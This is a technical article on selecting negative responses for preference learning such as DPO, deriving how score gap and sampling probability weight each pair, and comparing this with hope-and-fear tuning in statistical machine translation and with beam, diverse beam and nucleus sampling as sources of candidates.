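# Choosing negative samples for preference learning: score gap and sampling probability

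## Why the score gap and the sampling probability both matter

Preference learning is a stage in training large language models. It usually comes after the model has learned to predict text and then to imitate good answers. Each training example contains a prompt, two responses, and a label marking which response is better. The two responses form a preference pair, in which the better one is called the chosen response and the worse one the negative, or rejected, response. Training on the pair raises the probability of the chosen response relative to that of the negative.

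The labels can come from human annotators, a stronger language model, or a program that computes a quality score. The responses often come from the model being trained, which generates a set of them, called the candidate pool, for each prompt. A scorer grades every response in the pool, and a rule then selects a chosen response and a negative. A pool of 64 leaves 63 possible negatives for each chosen response. These will vary in quality, from almost as good as the chosen response to plainly bad, and in how likely the model was to generate them.

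How much the model can learn from a preference pair depends partly on the negative's score gap and sampling probability. The score gap is the difference in quality score between the chosen response and the negative. The sampling probability is the probability that the model being trained gives to the whole negative response. If the gap is wide, the label is probably right and the contrast is worth learning. If the negative has a high sampling probability, training corrects a mistake that the model actually makes. But a reasonably good model rarely produces its worst responses, so choosing negatives with the widest gap tends to select ones that the model would hardly ever write.

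The source of the responses therefore matters. Gao, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, call data on-policy if the model in training generates them at the current training step. By that strict definition, pairs that the model generated before its first update become off-policy after that update. People commonly also call responses from a recent version of the model on-policy.

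### The probability of a whole response

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and draws one. It stops when it draws a special end-of-sequence token. The probability of the response $y$ to the prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its $T$ tokens, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum:

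$$\log \pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

$\pi$ stands for the model (called the policy in the literature) and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. Decoding methods that cut off unlikely tokens or search for likely sequences change how often a response appears in a pool, but not the probability the model gives it.

Each extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below one, so long responses have small probabilities even when the model gives every token a high probability. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a total probability of about 0.00003. A response of 20 tokens, each with probability 0.7, has a total probability of about 0.0008, roughly thirty times higher, even though each of its tokens is less likely. Papers therefore often report the log-likelihood per token, which is the sum above divided by $T$. By that measure,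 the longer response is more likely.

The same bias appears outside language. In *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) train networks that build a delivery route stop by stop, and find that summed log-probabilities can favour short routes. They partly correct for this by dividing the sum by $T$ raised to a power of 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the problem. They also warn that a length-adjusted figure is only a scoring function, and no longer the log-probability under any distribution the network samples from. Likewise, a negative with a high likelihood per token may still be a text that a language model would almost never produce word for word.

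### Scores and noisy labels

A score is a number $r(x,y)$ for the quality of a response to a prompt. It can come from a translation metric, from a language model acting as judge, or from a reward model, which is a model trained to give such scores. The usual link between scores and preference labels is the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point. With the prompt left out of the notation, it gives the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ as

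$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)}+e^{r(y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The probability that the label is right depends only on the gap between the two scores. The label is right 50% of the time at a gap of 0, 73% at 1, 95% at 3, and more than 99% at 5. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, and *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) uses this fact to define when two reward functions are equivalent. Multiplying the scores does change the probabilities, so a gap of 2 means little unless the scale is known.

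Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, describe how a labelled pair is generated. A prompt is drawn at random, the model samples two responses independently, and a biased coin decides the label. The probability of a given pair of responses is therefore the product of their two sampling probabilities. Kim and colleagues argue that more data will reduce the uncertainty in the prompts and responses but not in the labels, because annotators are subjective and contradict themselves from one day to the next. They base this argument on how annotation works and do not measure how fast the errors fall as the score gap widens, so the percentages above remain a prediction of the preference model.

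If a program labels the pair by comparing two scores, it always chooses the response with the higher score, so the uncertainty comes from the scores themselves. A wide gap still helps, because the errors in the two scores must together exceed the gap to reverse the order.

### What the DPO loss does with a pair

The older way to train on preferences first trains a reward model to predict the labels. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to maximize the reward model's score minus a penalty for differing from the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model's starting state. The penalty is a constant $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

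Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, folds the two steps into one. The derivation starts from a known result: the model that maximizes expected score minus the KL penalty has the form

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the score gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$. Nobody can compute $Z$ in practice, because it runs over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only their difference, so it cancels. What remains of the score is the implicit reward, defined for the model in training $\pi_\theta$ as

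$$\hat r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The DPO loss for a chosen response $y_w$ and a negative $y_l$ is the negative log-probability of the observed label, with implicit rewards in the place of scores:

$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w)-\hat r(y_l)\big)$$

Training moves the parameters $\theta$ against the gradient of this loss, that is, in the direction

$$-\nabla\mathcal L=\beta\;\sigma\big(\hat r(y_l)-\hat r(y_w)\big)\;\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\big]$$

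The term in square brackets gives the direction of the update, which raises the likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the negative. The $\sigma$ factor is a weight between zero and one that is large when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly and small when they rank it correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weight.

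At the start of training, the model is a copy of the reference model, so every ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is 1, every implicit reward is 0, and every pair gets the weight $\sigma(0)=\tfrac12$. The weight is the same whether the model would write the negative in half its samples or once in a million, and whether the score gap is small or large. The bracketed term still differs between pairs, because log-probabilities do not all respond equally to a change in the parameters, and pushing down very unlikely responses can itself do harm. Sampling probability therefore affects the weighting only through which pairs the dataset contains. In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues outline, the reference model samples both responses, so each pair's expected frequency is proportional to the product of its two probabilities. A rule that selects pairs from a candidate pool changes those frequencies.

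The score gap also affects the update through the labels. Kim and colleagues write the DPO loss of a pair as an average over its two possible labels, and we can derive the first update from that form. If the label favours $y_1$ with probability $p$, the updates from right and wrong labels have opposite signs and partly cancel, leaving a net coefficient of $\tfrac{\beta}{2}(2p-1)$. Under Bradley-Terry, $2p-1$ equals $\tanh(\Delta/2)$, where $\Delta$ is the score gap. This factor grows in proportion to the gap when the gap is small, reaches 0.46 at a gap of 1 and 0.91 at a gap of 3, and barely increases past 5. When the labels come from a scorer, nothing cancels, so even a pair whose scores differ by 0.01 gets the full coefficient of $\tfrac{\beta}{2}$.

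The score gap doesn't enter the weight later in training either. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs under a closely related loss that has no reference model. In one pair, the scores differ by 10 and the model rates the responses about equally. In the other, the scores differ by only 0.01, but the model strongly favours the wrong response. The weights are about 0.50 and 0.92, so the loss weights the trivial pair nearly twice as heavily as the important one.

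### The gradient of expected score, pair by pair

How much ought a pair to count? One reference point is the effect of each pair on the model's expected score, the average score of the responses that it samples, $J=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)$. Write $g(y)$ for $\nabla\log\pi(y)$, the direction in parameter space that makes response $y$ more probable. Since $\nabla\pi(y)=\pi(y)\,g(y)$, the gradient of the expected score is

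$$\nabla J=\mathbb E\big[r(y)\,g(y)\big]$$

with the average taken over responses that the model samples. This is the ordinary policy gradient of reinforcement learning. One further fact is needed. The probabilities of all responses add up to one whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero, and therefore $\mathbb E[g(y)]=0$.

Now let the model draw two responses independently, with scores $r_1$ and $r_2$ and directions $g_1$ and $g_2$, and multiply out the product of the differences:

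$$\mathbb E\big[(r_1-r_2)(g_1-g_2)\big]=\mathbb E[r_1g_1]-\mathbb E[r_1g_2]-\mathbb E[r_2g_1]+\mathbb E[r_2g_2]$$

Because the draws are independent, each mixed term splits into a product such as $\mathbb E[r_1]\,\mathbb E[g_2]$, which is zero. The two terms that survive both equal $\nabla J$. Hence

$$\nabla J=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[(r_1-r_2)(g_1-g_2)\big]$$

The expectation runs over ordered draws, so two different responses $a$ and $b$ come up in either order, each time with probability $\pi(a)\pi(b)$ and each time with the same contribution, because both differences flip their sign together. Collecting the two orders removes the one half:

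$$\nabla J=\sum_{\{a,b\}}\pi(a)\,\pi(b)\,\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)\big(g(a)-g(b)\big)$$

The last factor is the direction that DPO also uses. It is multiplied by the two sampling probabilities and the score gap. For a given chosen response, that response's probability is the same across all possible negatives, so their relative weights depend only on each negative's own probability times its score gap. A negative contributes nothing if its gap is zero or if the model never writes it.

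The identity was already known in reinforcement learning as the two-sample case of the leave-one-out method. Reinforcement learning often subtracts a baseline from each score to make the gradient estimate less noisy, and the leave-one-out method uses the average score of the other samples for the same prompt. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) applies this method to language models and credits it to Kool et al. (2019). With two samples, the baseline is the other sample's score, and the formula becomes $\tfrac12(r_1-r_2)(g_1-g_2)$, which is the expression above before averaging. Wu et al. (2023) had already derived a pairwise form in a different way.

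*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proves that the leave-one-out gradient for a group of any size equals the average of the two-sample expression over all pairs in the group. A method that seems to grade responses one at a time therefore also trains on every pair, weighted by its score gap. The baseline for each response must leave out that response's own score. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that including it multiplies the expected gradient by $(G-1)/G$ for a group of $G$, which halves the gradient for two samples.

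A rule that keeps some pairs and drops others biases the gradient. *PAIR* (Nomand, Voss and colleagues, 2026) shows that each pair's contribution falls short in proportion to its probability of being left out. Dividing each retained pair's contribution by its probability of selection corrects the bias, provided that every pair had a nonzero probability. A fixed rule such as "best against worst" gives most pairs in a pool zero probability, so no reweighting can recover the full gradient.

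Pairs generated by an earlier version of the model also need a correction. For each of the two responses, the pairwise formula of Wu and colleagues multiplies the pair's contribution by the ratio of the response's current probability to its probability when it was sampled. If the model has since become ten times less likely to write a certain bad response, a stored pair with that response as its negative counts for a tenth of what it did, other things being equal. Plain DPO does not make this adjustment.

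The identity does not show that probability times gap is the best rule for selecting DPO pairs. It describes one small step on the expected score, with all pairs included. DPO takes many steps on a fixed set of pairs, and its weights on those pairs change as the model changes. It also has a different target, the reference model reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, though this difference in targets does not affect the first step, because the KL penalty has zero gradient where the model and the reference coincide. Zhang and colleagues added the gap to a preference loss as an extra weight on each pair, and got better solutions to routing and packing problems than with the unweighted loss. But they offer the resemblance to the policy gradient only as a local motivation, and say it establishes neither convergence nor a higher expected score. Whether their gain would carry over to language models is an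 open question, because in their problems the program computes the exact value of every solution, whereas the score of a text is an estimate.

### A worked example with four responses

Suppose that a model can give four responses to a prompt, A to D, and that A is the chosen response. (In a real model each letter would stand for a family of similar texts, as single texts have minute probabilities.)

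| Response | Sampling probability | Score | Gap to A | Probability × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (chosen) | 0.30 | 8 | – | – |
| B | 0.40 | 7 | 1 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.25 | 3 | 5 | 1.25 |
| D | 0.05 | 0 | 8 | 0.40 |

B is the most likely negative and D is the worst, and each contributes 0.40. C is neither, but it contributes about three times as much as either of them. D would match C's contribution if its probability roughly tripled, to just under 0.16.

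B has a further drawback as the negative sample. It scores 7, above the model's average of 5.95, so its advantage over C and D outweighs its deficit against A, and the gradient of expected score summed over all its pairs makes B more probable. A dataset that always pairs A with B makes B less probable instead. The choice of A as the positive sample is also open to question. When the positive sample's probability is included, the pair A and C contributes 0.375 to the gradient and the pair B and C contributes 0.40, because the model generates B more often than A, though B scores a point less.

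DPO on randomly sampled pairs would rank the negatives somewhat differently. If one score point equals one unit in the Bradley-Terry formula, noisy labels leave a factor of $\tanh(\Delta/2)$ in the first update. Replacing the gap with this factor gives 0.18 for B, 0.25 for C and 0.05 for D. C still leads, but B is now close behind, and D drops far back because the factor is hardly larger for a gap of 8 than for a gap of 5.

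Selecting the negative from a pool can overturn this. The model writes D only once in twenty attempts, but D appears in about 19% of pools of four responses and about 96% of pools of 64. With pools of 64, a rule that pairs the best response with the worst almost always makes D the negative, and these pairs have the same starting weight of one half as any other pair. This is one reason to choose the negative by its position in the reward ranking instead of always taking the worst response.

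The calculation also assumes that the distances between scores are meaningful. A metric that ranked the four responses in the same order but gave C 6.5 points would reduce C's value to 0.375, slightly below the other two. Many metrics and judges offer little assurance that their scores are reliable beyond the ranking.

### Three senses of "hard negative"

Researchers often recommend "hard negatives", meaning negatives that the model has trouble distinguishing from the chosen response. The term is ambiguous because a negative can be hard for at least three reasons, which affect the gradient differently.

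A negative can be hard in three ways, each with a different effect on the pairwise identity. First, the model may give it a high sampling probability, perhaps higher than that of the chosen response, which raises the pair's contribution. Second, it may score nearly as well as the chosen response. The narrower score gap lowers the pair's contribution and, under Bradley-Terry, makes the label less reliable. Third, its text may be similar to the chosen response, as when a solution to a sum copies it up to one wrong digit. Similar text affects the last factor of the identity, the difference between the two directions $g(a)-g(b)$. If two responses share their opening tokens, the terms for those tokens cancel exactly, so the update depends only on the terms from the first differing token onward.

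A negative can have one or several of these properties. Response B in the example is hard because the model is likely to produce it and because it scores nearly as well, and these two effects work against each other. The solution with the wrong digit is hard because its text is similar to the correct solution, but a strict scorer would give it zero, and the model may or may not be prone to that mistake. We therefore cannot assess advice to use or avoid hard negatives until we know which kind is meant.

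## Machine translation in 2012: adding model score and error to pick the negative

Developers of statistical machine translation had to choose negatives more than a decade before DPO. Their systems built a translation from rules, each of which turned a phrase or pattern in the source sentence into one in the target language. A derivation $d$ is the record of which rules were applied and where. Each derivation has a list of numbers $h(d)$, called its features, such as the probabilities of its rules and the log-probability that a language model assigns to the output. The system's score for a derivation is a weighted sum, $s(d)=w\cdot h(d)$, and decoding is the search for the derivation with the highest score. Tuning the system means finding good weights $w$, using a few thousand sentences with existing human translations, called references.

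The candidate pool was usually an n-best list, the $n$ translations that the system scores highest for a sentence. The quality score was BLEU. It computes the shares of the output's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference, takes the geometric mean of the four shares, and applies a penalty if the output is too short. The result lies between 0 and 1, and most papers multiply it by 100. BLEU adds up its counts over a whole test set. A single sentence often scores zero, because the geometric mean is zero whenever the output shares no four-word sequence with the reference. A common fix, BLEU+1, adds one to the counts.

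### Why the reference could not serve as the chosen response

Pairing the reference with the system's own output, the obvious choice, was often impossible because many references were unreachable. If a reference contained a word that the system had never seen in training, no derivation could produce that reference, so it had no features to compare with those of the output.

Training a system to reproduce the reference translation could also do harm. Chiang (2012), in *Hope and Fear for Discriminative Training of Statistical Translation Models*, discusses an Arabic sentence about a piece of salted biscuit, a "pretzel", that blocked a man's throat. The human translator wrote that a pretzel, a salted biscuit, became lodged in his throat. A system could match this wording exactly if it had one faulty rule translating the Arabic for "blocked piece of" as "a pretzel" and another translating the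 Arabic for "pretzel" as "became lodged in". Training towards that derivation would strengthen both rules.

Chiang therefore took both halves of the pair from what the system could readily produce. Write $\ell(d)$ for the error of a derivation, the amount by which its translation falls short of the reference in BLEU. The two selections, which owe their names to Kevin Knight, are

$$d_{\text{hope}}=\arg\max_d\,\big[s(d)-\ell(d)\big],\qquad d_{\text{fear}}=\arg\max_d\,\big[s(d)+\ell(d)\big]$$

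The hope and fear translations both have high model scores. The hope translation has a low error, while the fear translation, which is the negative, has a high error.

### The margin loss and one update

The loss for a sentence compares the hope with every other derivation:

$$L(w)=\max_d\Big\{\big[\ell(d)-\ell(d_{\text{hope}})\big]-\big[s(d_{\text{hope}})-s(d)\big]\Big\}$$

The first bracket is the score gap in BLEU. The second is the margin by which the model scores the hope above $d$. The loss is zero once the hope's model score exceeds that of every alternative by at least the BLEU gap between them, so a much worse translation must score much further below the hope than a slightly worse one. The terms for the hope are the same for every $d$, so the derivation that attains the maximum is the fear.

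In its simplest form, training on one sentence goes as follows:

1. With the current weights, find the hope and hold it fixed.
2. Find the fear.
3. Set $w\leftarrow w+\eta\,[h(d_{\text{hope}})-h(d_{\text{fear}})]$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.
4. Go on to the next sentence with the new weights.

Chiang's better results came from the margin infused relaxed algorithm (MIRA), which computes how far to move the weights. For a single pair, it divides the shortfall in the margin by the squared length of the feature difference, and caps the result at $\eta$. Suppose the fear has 2 more units of error than the hope, the hope's model score is only 0.5 higher, and the feature difference has a squared length of 3. The shortfall is 1.5, so an uncapped step is 0.5 times the feature difference. This raises the hope's lead in model score by $0.5\times 3=1.5$, to 2. Chiang's full version searches for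 a new fear after each adjustment and keeps the earlier fears, so one sentence can supply several negatives.

The update has the same direction as in DPO. If we exponentiate and normalize the linear scores to get probabilities, the normalizer cancels between two translations of the same sentence, and the bracket in the DPO gradient becomes the difference in features. The stopping point differs because the score gap here sets the lead that the hope has to reach, while the DPO loss contains no score gap.

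Chiang also connects the rule to the gradient of the expected error with respect to $w$. This gradient equals the shift in the average features when we tilt the model's distribution slightly towards translations with more error. We can estimate it by tilting the distribution both towards error and away from it, then taking the difference between the average features. If we make the tilt large and replace each average with the features of the single highest-scoring derivation under the tilted score, the two derivations are the fear and the hope. Both approximations are crude, so the argument motivates the rule but doesn't show that each update reduces the expected error.

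### How the weight on error decides the negative

For the four responses in the earlier example, we can use the natural logarithm of the sampling probability as the model score and 8 minus the quality score as the error. With a weight $\lambda$ on the error, the fear is the response $y$ that maximizes $\log\pi(y)+\lambda\,(8-r(y))$.

| λ | B | C | D | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.82 | −0.89 | −2.20 | B |
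| 0.3 | −0.62 | 0.11 | −0.60 | C |
| 1 | 0.08 | 3.61 | 5.00 | D |

Depending on the weight $\lambda$, the same formula can pick the most likely negative, the worst one or the one in between. The choice switches from B to C at $\lambda\approx0.12$ and from C to D at $\lambda\approx0.54$. The weight has so much influence because the rule is equivalent to ranking negatives by $\pi(y)\,e^{\lambda\cdot\text{gap}}$, which puts the gap in the exponent, whereas the pairwise identity multiplies the probability by the gap. At $\lambda=1$, each extra point of error makes up for a 2.7-fold drop in probability, so D's three extra points easily outweigh its being five times less likely than C.

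The hope also depends on $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is below about 0.29, the hope is B, because B is more likely than A and only one point worse. At 0.1, B is both the hope and the fear, so the pair provides no training signal. Between 0.12 and 0.29, the rule pairs B with C, which was also the pair that contributed most to the gradient of expected score.

Chiang gave the error a weight of 1 in both selections, but the scale of a linear model's score is not fixed. Doubling every weight in $w$ leaves the system's translations unchanged but halves the influence of error on the choice of fear. The effective $\lambda$ therefore changes during training. A language model's log-probabilities have a fixed scale, so practitioners have to choose $\lambda$ for each quality score.

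### The Arabic-English experiment

Chiang tested the method on a large Arabic-English system, using a small model with 13 features and a large one that added some 10,000 to 20,000 features recording individual words and word pairs. He tuned the weights in ten passes over 3,011 lines of news, web and newsgroup text. He kept the weights from the pass with the highest BLEU on 1,357 development lines and measured the result on 1,313 test lines. The usual tuning method of the time, minimum error rate training (MERT), searches directly for weights that improve the BLEU of the top translations, and is reliable only for a few dozen features.

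| Model | Training | Test BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Small | MERT | 45.2 |
| Small | Minimum expected error | 44.8 |
| Small | Hope and fear, fixed step | 44.9 |
| Small | Hope and fear, MIRA | 44.9 |
| Large | Hope and fear, fixed step | 45.2 |
| Large | Hope and fear, MIRA, processors average their weights | 45.9 |
| Large | Hope and fear, MIRA, processors exchange their pairs | 47.3 |
| Large | As above, with a separate step size for each feature | 47.6 |

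The best system beat MERT by 2.4 BLEU, but the choice of negative does not account for all of this gain. On the small model, hope and fear scored slightly below MERT. The gain appeared only with the extra features, and 1.4 points of it came from the way the processors shared their work. Chiang varied the weight on error for the hope from 0.2 to 5. Heavier weights gave better translations early in training but worse ones at the end, which is evidence against always training towards the best available translation. He left the weight for the fear at 1, so the experiment doesn't compare likely negatives with very bad ones.

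### Ramp loss and pairwise ranking

Gimpel and Smith (2012), in *Structured Ramp Loss Minimization for Machine Translation*, call the search for the fear cost-augmented decoding and the search for the hope cost-diminished decoding. They minimize the difference between the two maxima directly:

$$L_{\text{ramp}}=-\max_d\big[s(d)-\ell(d)\big]+\max_d\big[s(d)+\ell(d)\big]$$

When the hope translation is fixed, this loss exceeds Chiang's by a constant, twice the hope's error, so the two have the same gradients. Gimpel and Smith argue that several well-known tuning methods minimize some form of ramp loss, although their inventors described them differently.

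They also tried replacing one side of the pair with the system's current top translation. Training the top translation against the fear ended in single-digit BLEU, and training the hope against the top translation did well on the tuning data but failed to generalize. Only training the hope against the fear avoided both problems. It averaged 36.8 BLEU over seven test sets in three language pairs, compared with 36.6 for both MERT and pairwise ranking. They multiplied the error by 10 in both selections and report that 1 and 5 also worked well, so the result was less sensitive to the weight in real n-best lists than the example with four responses would suggest.

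*Tuning as Ranking* (Hopkins and May, 2011) introduces pairwise ranking optimization (PRO), which selects pairs of translations by score gap and does not use the model score. For each sentence, PRO draws 5,000 random pairs from the pool, discards those that differ by less than 0.05 in BLEU+1 (5 points on the usual scale), and keeps the 50 with the widest gaps. A standard classifier then learns weights that rank the pairs correctly. Hopkins and May favour wide gaps because they want the system to tell good translations from bad ones, and care less about small differences. In twelve comparisons, PRO did about as well as MERT and MIRA or better. Results were similar when they drew only 100 pairs and accepted pairs with wider gaps with higher probability.

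Only the n-best list keeps PRO's negatives plausible, and Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2013), in *A Tale about PRO and Monsters*, found a case in which it failed. They tuned an Arabic-English system on the longer half of their tuning sentences. In the first round, the negatives averaged 45 words and a BLEU+1 of 37.6. By the third round they averaged 261 words and 2.2, while the chosen translations stayed at 46 words and about 52. The system had overcorrected the length of its output and produced some very long translations. PRO keeps translations from all earlier rounds in its pool, and pairs containing these long ones had the widest BLEU+1 gaps, so PRO kept choosing them as negatives after the weights had changed.

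PRO's test BLEU fell to 44.7, against 47.5 for MERT and 47.8 for a version of MIRA that uses hopes and fears. MIRA reached 47.6 with PRO's sentence-level score, so the score did not cause the drop. Limiting the gap to 10 BLEU+1 points raised PRO to 47.9, limiting the difference in length raised it to 48.1, and accepting pairs at random instead of by widest gap raised it to 47.9. On the full tuning set, where unmodified PRO already reached 47.8, none of these changes helped much, and random acceptance lowered BLEU by 0.2. Choosing the widest gaps lowered BLEU substantially only when the pool contained degenerate text.

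### What carries over to neural models

A neural model can compute the probability of any text, so every reference is reachable. Jehl, Lawrence and Riezler (2019), in *Learning Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Models from Weak Feedback with Bipolar Ramp Loss*, still trained towards the hope candidate instead of the reference, partly because many tasks have no references and partly because training towards a reference can leave a model giving low probability to everything it generates. *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2017) reports that the candidate with the highest BLEU worked slightly better than the human reference as the target of a margin loss. That loss used the candidate with the highest model score as the negative, so error affected only the size of the required margin.

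Jehl and colleagues tested hope and fear on a model that turns questions about geography into database queries. A query scores 1 if it retrieves the right answer and 0 otherwise. All wrong queries therefore have the same score gap, and the fear is the most probable wrong query in a list of ten. Training on right and wrong queries together raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 57.5 to 69.0. Using the model's top query as the chosen response gave 60.5, and using it as the negative gave 64.2. Because scores are only 0 or 1, both variants waste part of the data. The first has no pair to learn from when the top query is wrong, because that query is also the fear. The second has none when the top query is right, because that query is also the hope.

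The linear update doesn't transfer exactly to neural networks. In a linear model, features shared by the hope and fear outputs cancel, and a single step can produce exactly the required margin. In a neural network, a word's contribution depends on the words before it, and each update changes the gradients for the next. Jehl and colleagues imitated the cancellation by not updating on tokens that occur in both outputs, which raised F1 further, to 69.9.

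Relying on sentence-level BLEU was a weakness that a reward model avoids by scoring each response separately. Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2012), in *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations*, traced PRO's overly short outputs partly to the smoothing in BLEU+1, which raises the word-match component but not the brevity penalty. A rough score may still be enough for choosing the pair. Tan, Xia and colleagues (2013), in *A Corpus Level MIRA Tuning Strategy for Machine Translation*, picked hopes and fears with a smoothed sentence score and used exact BLEU over the whole tuning set only to compute the step. With 228 features, this beat two standard versions of MIRA on most of their Chinese-English test sets, usually by a few tenths of a point.

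A badly chosen score can make translations worse. In one experiment, Jehl and colleagues had no reference translations, so they scored outputs by their overlap with a related Wikipedia article. Selecting both hope and fear by that score lowered BLEU from 15.6 to 15.0. BLEU rose to 15.9 when they instead used a likely translation that overlapped with an unrelated document as the negative.

Repeated decoding is the part that takes the most computation to keep. Chiang searched for a new fear translation each time he returned to a sentence, so his negatives changed with the current weights. DPO on a stored dataset keeps using the same negatives even after the model has stopped producing them. Jehl and colleagues decoded again for every input, but they chose negatives from short lists, which changes what the formula does. In the Wikipedia experiment, they added the probability of an output, which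 cannot exceed 1, to ten times its error on a scale from 0 to 1. As written, a difference of 0.1 in error outweighs any possible difference in probability. The beam search that produced the list of 16 candidates kept their negatives likely.

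## Beam search, diverse beam search and random sampling as sources of negatives

A selection rule can only choose negatives from the candidate pool, so the decoding method that fills the pool determines which negatives are available, as it did for Jehl and colleagues. The method affects how likely the candidates are and how much their quality scores differ.

### Beam search

Beam search builds $B$ responses in parallel, token by token, where $B$ is the beam width. At each step it extends every unfinished response with every token in the vocabulary and keeps the $B$ extensions with the highest total log-probability. The $B$ finished responses form the candidate pool. The procedure is deterministic, so the same model and prompt always give the same pool.

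Suppose a model writes captions for pictures using a beam width of three. The first word is "The" with probability 0.5, "A" with 0.3 and "Two" with 0.1, and the search keeps all three. After "The", the model gives "cat" 0.5 and "dog" 0.3. After "A", it gives "cat" 0.4 and "kitten" 0.3, and after "Two" it gives "cats" 0.8. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives 0.25 for "The cat", 0.15 for "The dog", 0.12 for "A cat", 0.09 for "A kitten" and 0.08 for "Two cats". The search keeps the first three, so it loses every caption that starts with "Two", and two of the three it keeps start with "The".

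When beam search generates a longer text, the candidates tend to share one likely opening. Vijayakumar, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) observe in *Diverse Beam Search* that the outputs are typically minor variations on a single sequence. Negatives from such a pool are therefore hard in two of the senses set out earlier, because the model assigns them high probability and because their text resembles that of the chosen response. Their scores are usually close together too, since a scorer tends to rate nearly identical texts similarly, though there are exceptions, such as the sum with one wrong digit.

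### Diverse beam search

Vijayakumar and colleagues divide the $B$ beams into groups that take turns at each step. The first group runs an ordinary beam search. Each later group pays a penalty for repeating what the earlier groups have chosen. Under the simplest penalty, Hamming diversity, a group ranks its extensions by

$$\log\pi(y_{\le t}\mid x)-\lambda\,n(y_t)$$

where $n(y_t)$ is the number of times that earlier groups have chosen the token $y_t$ at this position, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

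Here is the first step for the caption model, with three groups of one beam each and $\lambda=0.6$. Each group takes the word with the highest value in its column.

| First word | Log-probability | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | −0.69 | **−0.69** | −1.29 | **−1.29** |
| A | −1.20 | −1.20 | **−1.20** | −1.80 |
| Two | −2.30 | −2.30 | −2.30 | −2.30 |

Group 1 takes "The", which lowers that word's score enough for group 2 to take "A". The penalty applies to both words for group 3, but "The" still scores higher than "Two", so group 3 also starts with "The". The groups choose different second words. Group 1 takes "cat". Group 2 would also take "cat" after "A", but the penalty lowers its score from −0.92 to −1.52, so group 2 takes "kitten", which scores −1.20. Group 3 takes "dog", again because of the penalty on "cat".

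The pool now contains "The cat", "A kitten" and "The dog". Compared with ordinary beam search, the penalty has replaced "A cat" with a less likely caption. "Two cats" is still missing, and $\lambda$ would have to exceed 1.61 for the third group to start with "Two". Vijayakumar and colleagues found that values from 0.2 to 0.8 worked well for most tasks, but very high values produced ungrammatical text.

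The penalty steers each group away from earlier groups' choices whether those were good or bad, so it can widen the spread of scores in either direction. A very strong penalty would produce low-scoring negatives, but they would be broken sentences that the model would rarely write without the penalty.

Vijayakumar and colleagues measured the variety and quality of the lists but did not train on them. With lists of 20, diverse beam search produced about 2.4 times as many distinct four-word sequences as beam search on COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, and 1.7 times as many in English-French translation. The best translation in each list improved much less, from an average BLEU of 18.44 to 18.77. That average covers only the best translation in each list, so it leaves out the low-scoring translations from which negatives would come.

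Diverse beam search doesn't always lower the likelihood of the best candidate. On a second captioning set, the most likely caption in the list had an average log-probability of −6.53 with diverse beam search and −6.91 with beam search. This can happen because beam search is approximate, and the diversity penalty can make it keep a better path that it would otherwise have dropped.

### Temperature and nucleus sampling

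Random sampling draws each token according to the model's probabilities. Without modification, it fills the pool with responses in proportion to their sampling probabilities, as the pairwise identity in the first section assumes. Most users modify it to get better text. A temperature $T$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one, so a temperature below 1 shifts probability towards tokens that were already likely. Nucleus sampling, also called top-$p$ sampling, draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Top-$k$ sampling draws only from the $k$ most likely tokens.

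We can apply both to the four responses A to D from the first section, treating each as a single token.

| Sampling | A (score 8) | B (7) | C (3) | D (0) | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 5.95 | 2.38 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.286 | 0.508 | 0.198 | 0.008 | 6.44 | 1.88 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 0.316 | 0.421 | 0.263 | 0 | 6.26 | 2.00 |

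Both modifications raise the average score and narrow the spread, because the worst response in this example is also the rarest. At a temperature of 0.5, D still appears in about 40% of pools of 64, compared with 96% for unmodified sampling, so a rule that always picks the worst response would still pick D fairly often. Nucleus sampling removes D, so the same rule would pick C, the negative with the largest product of probability and gap.

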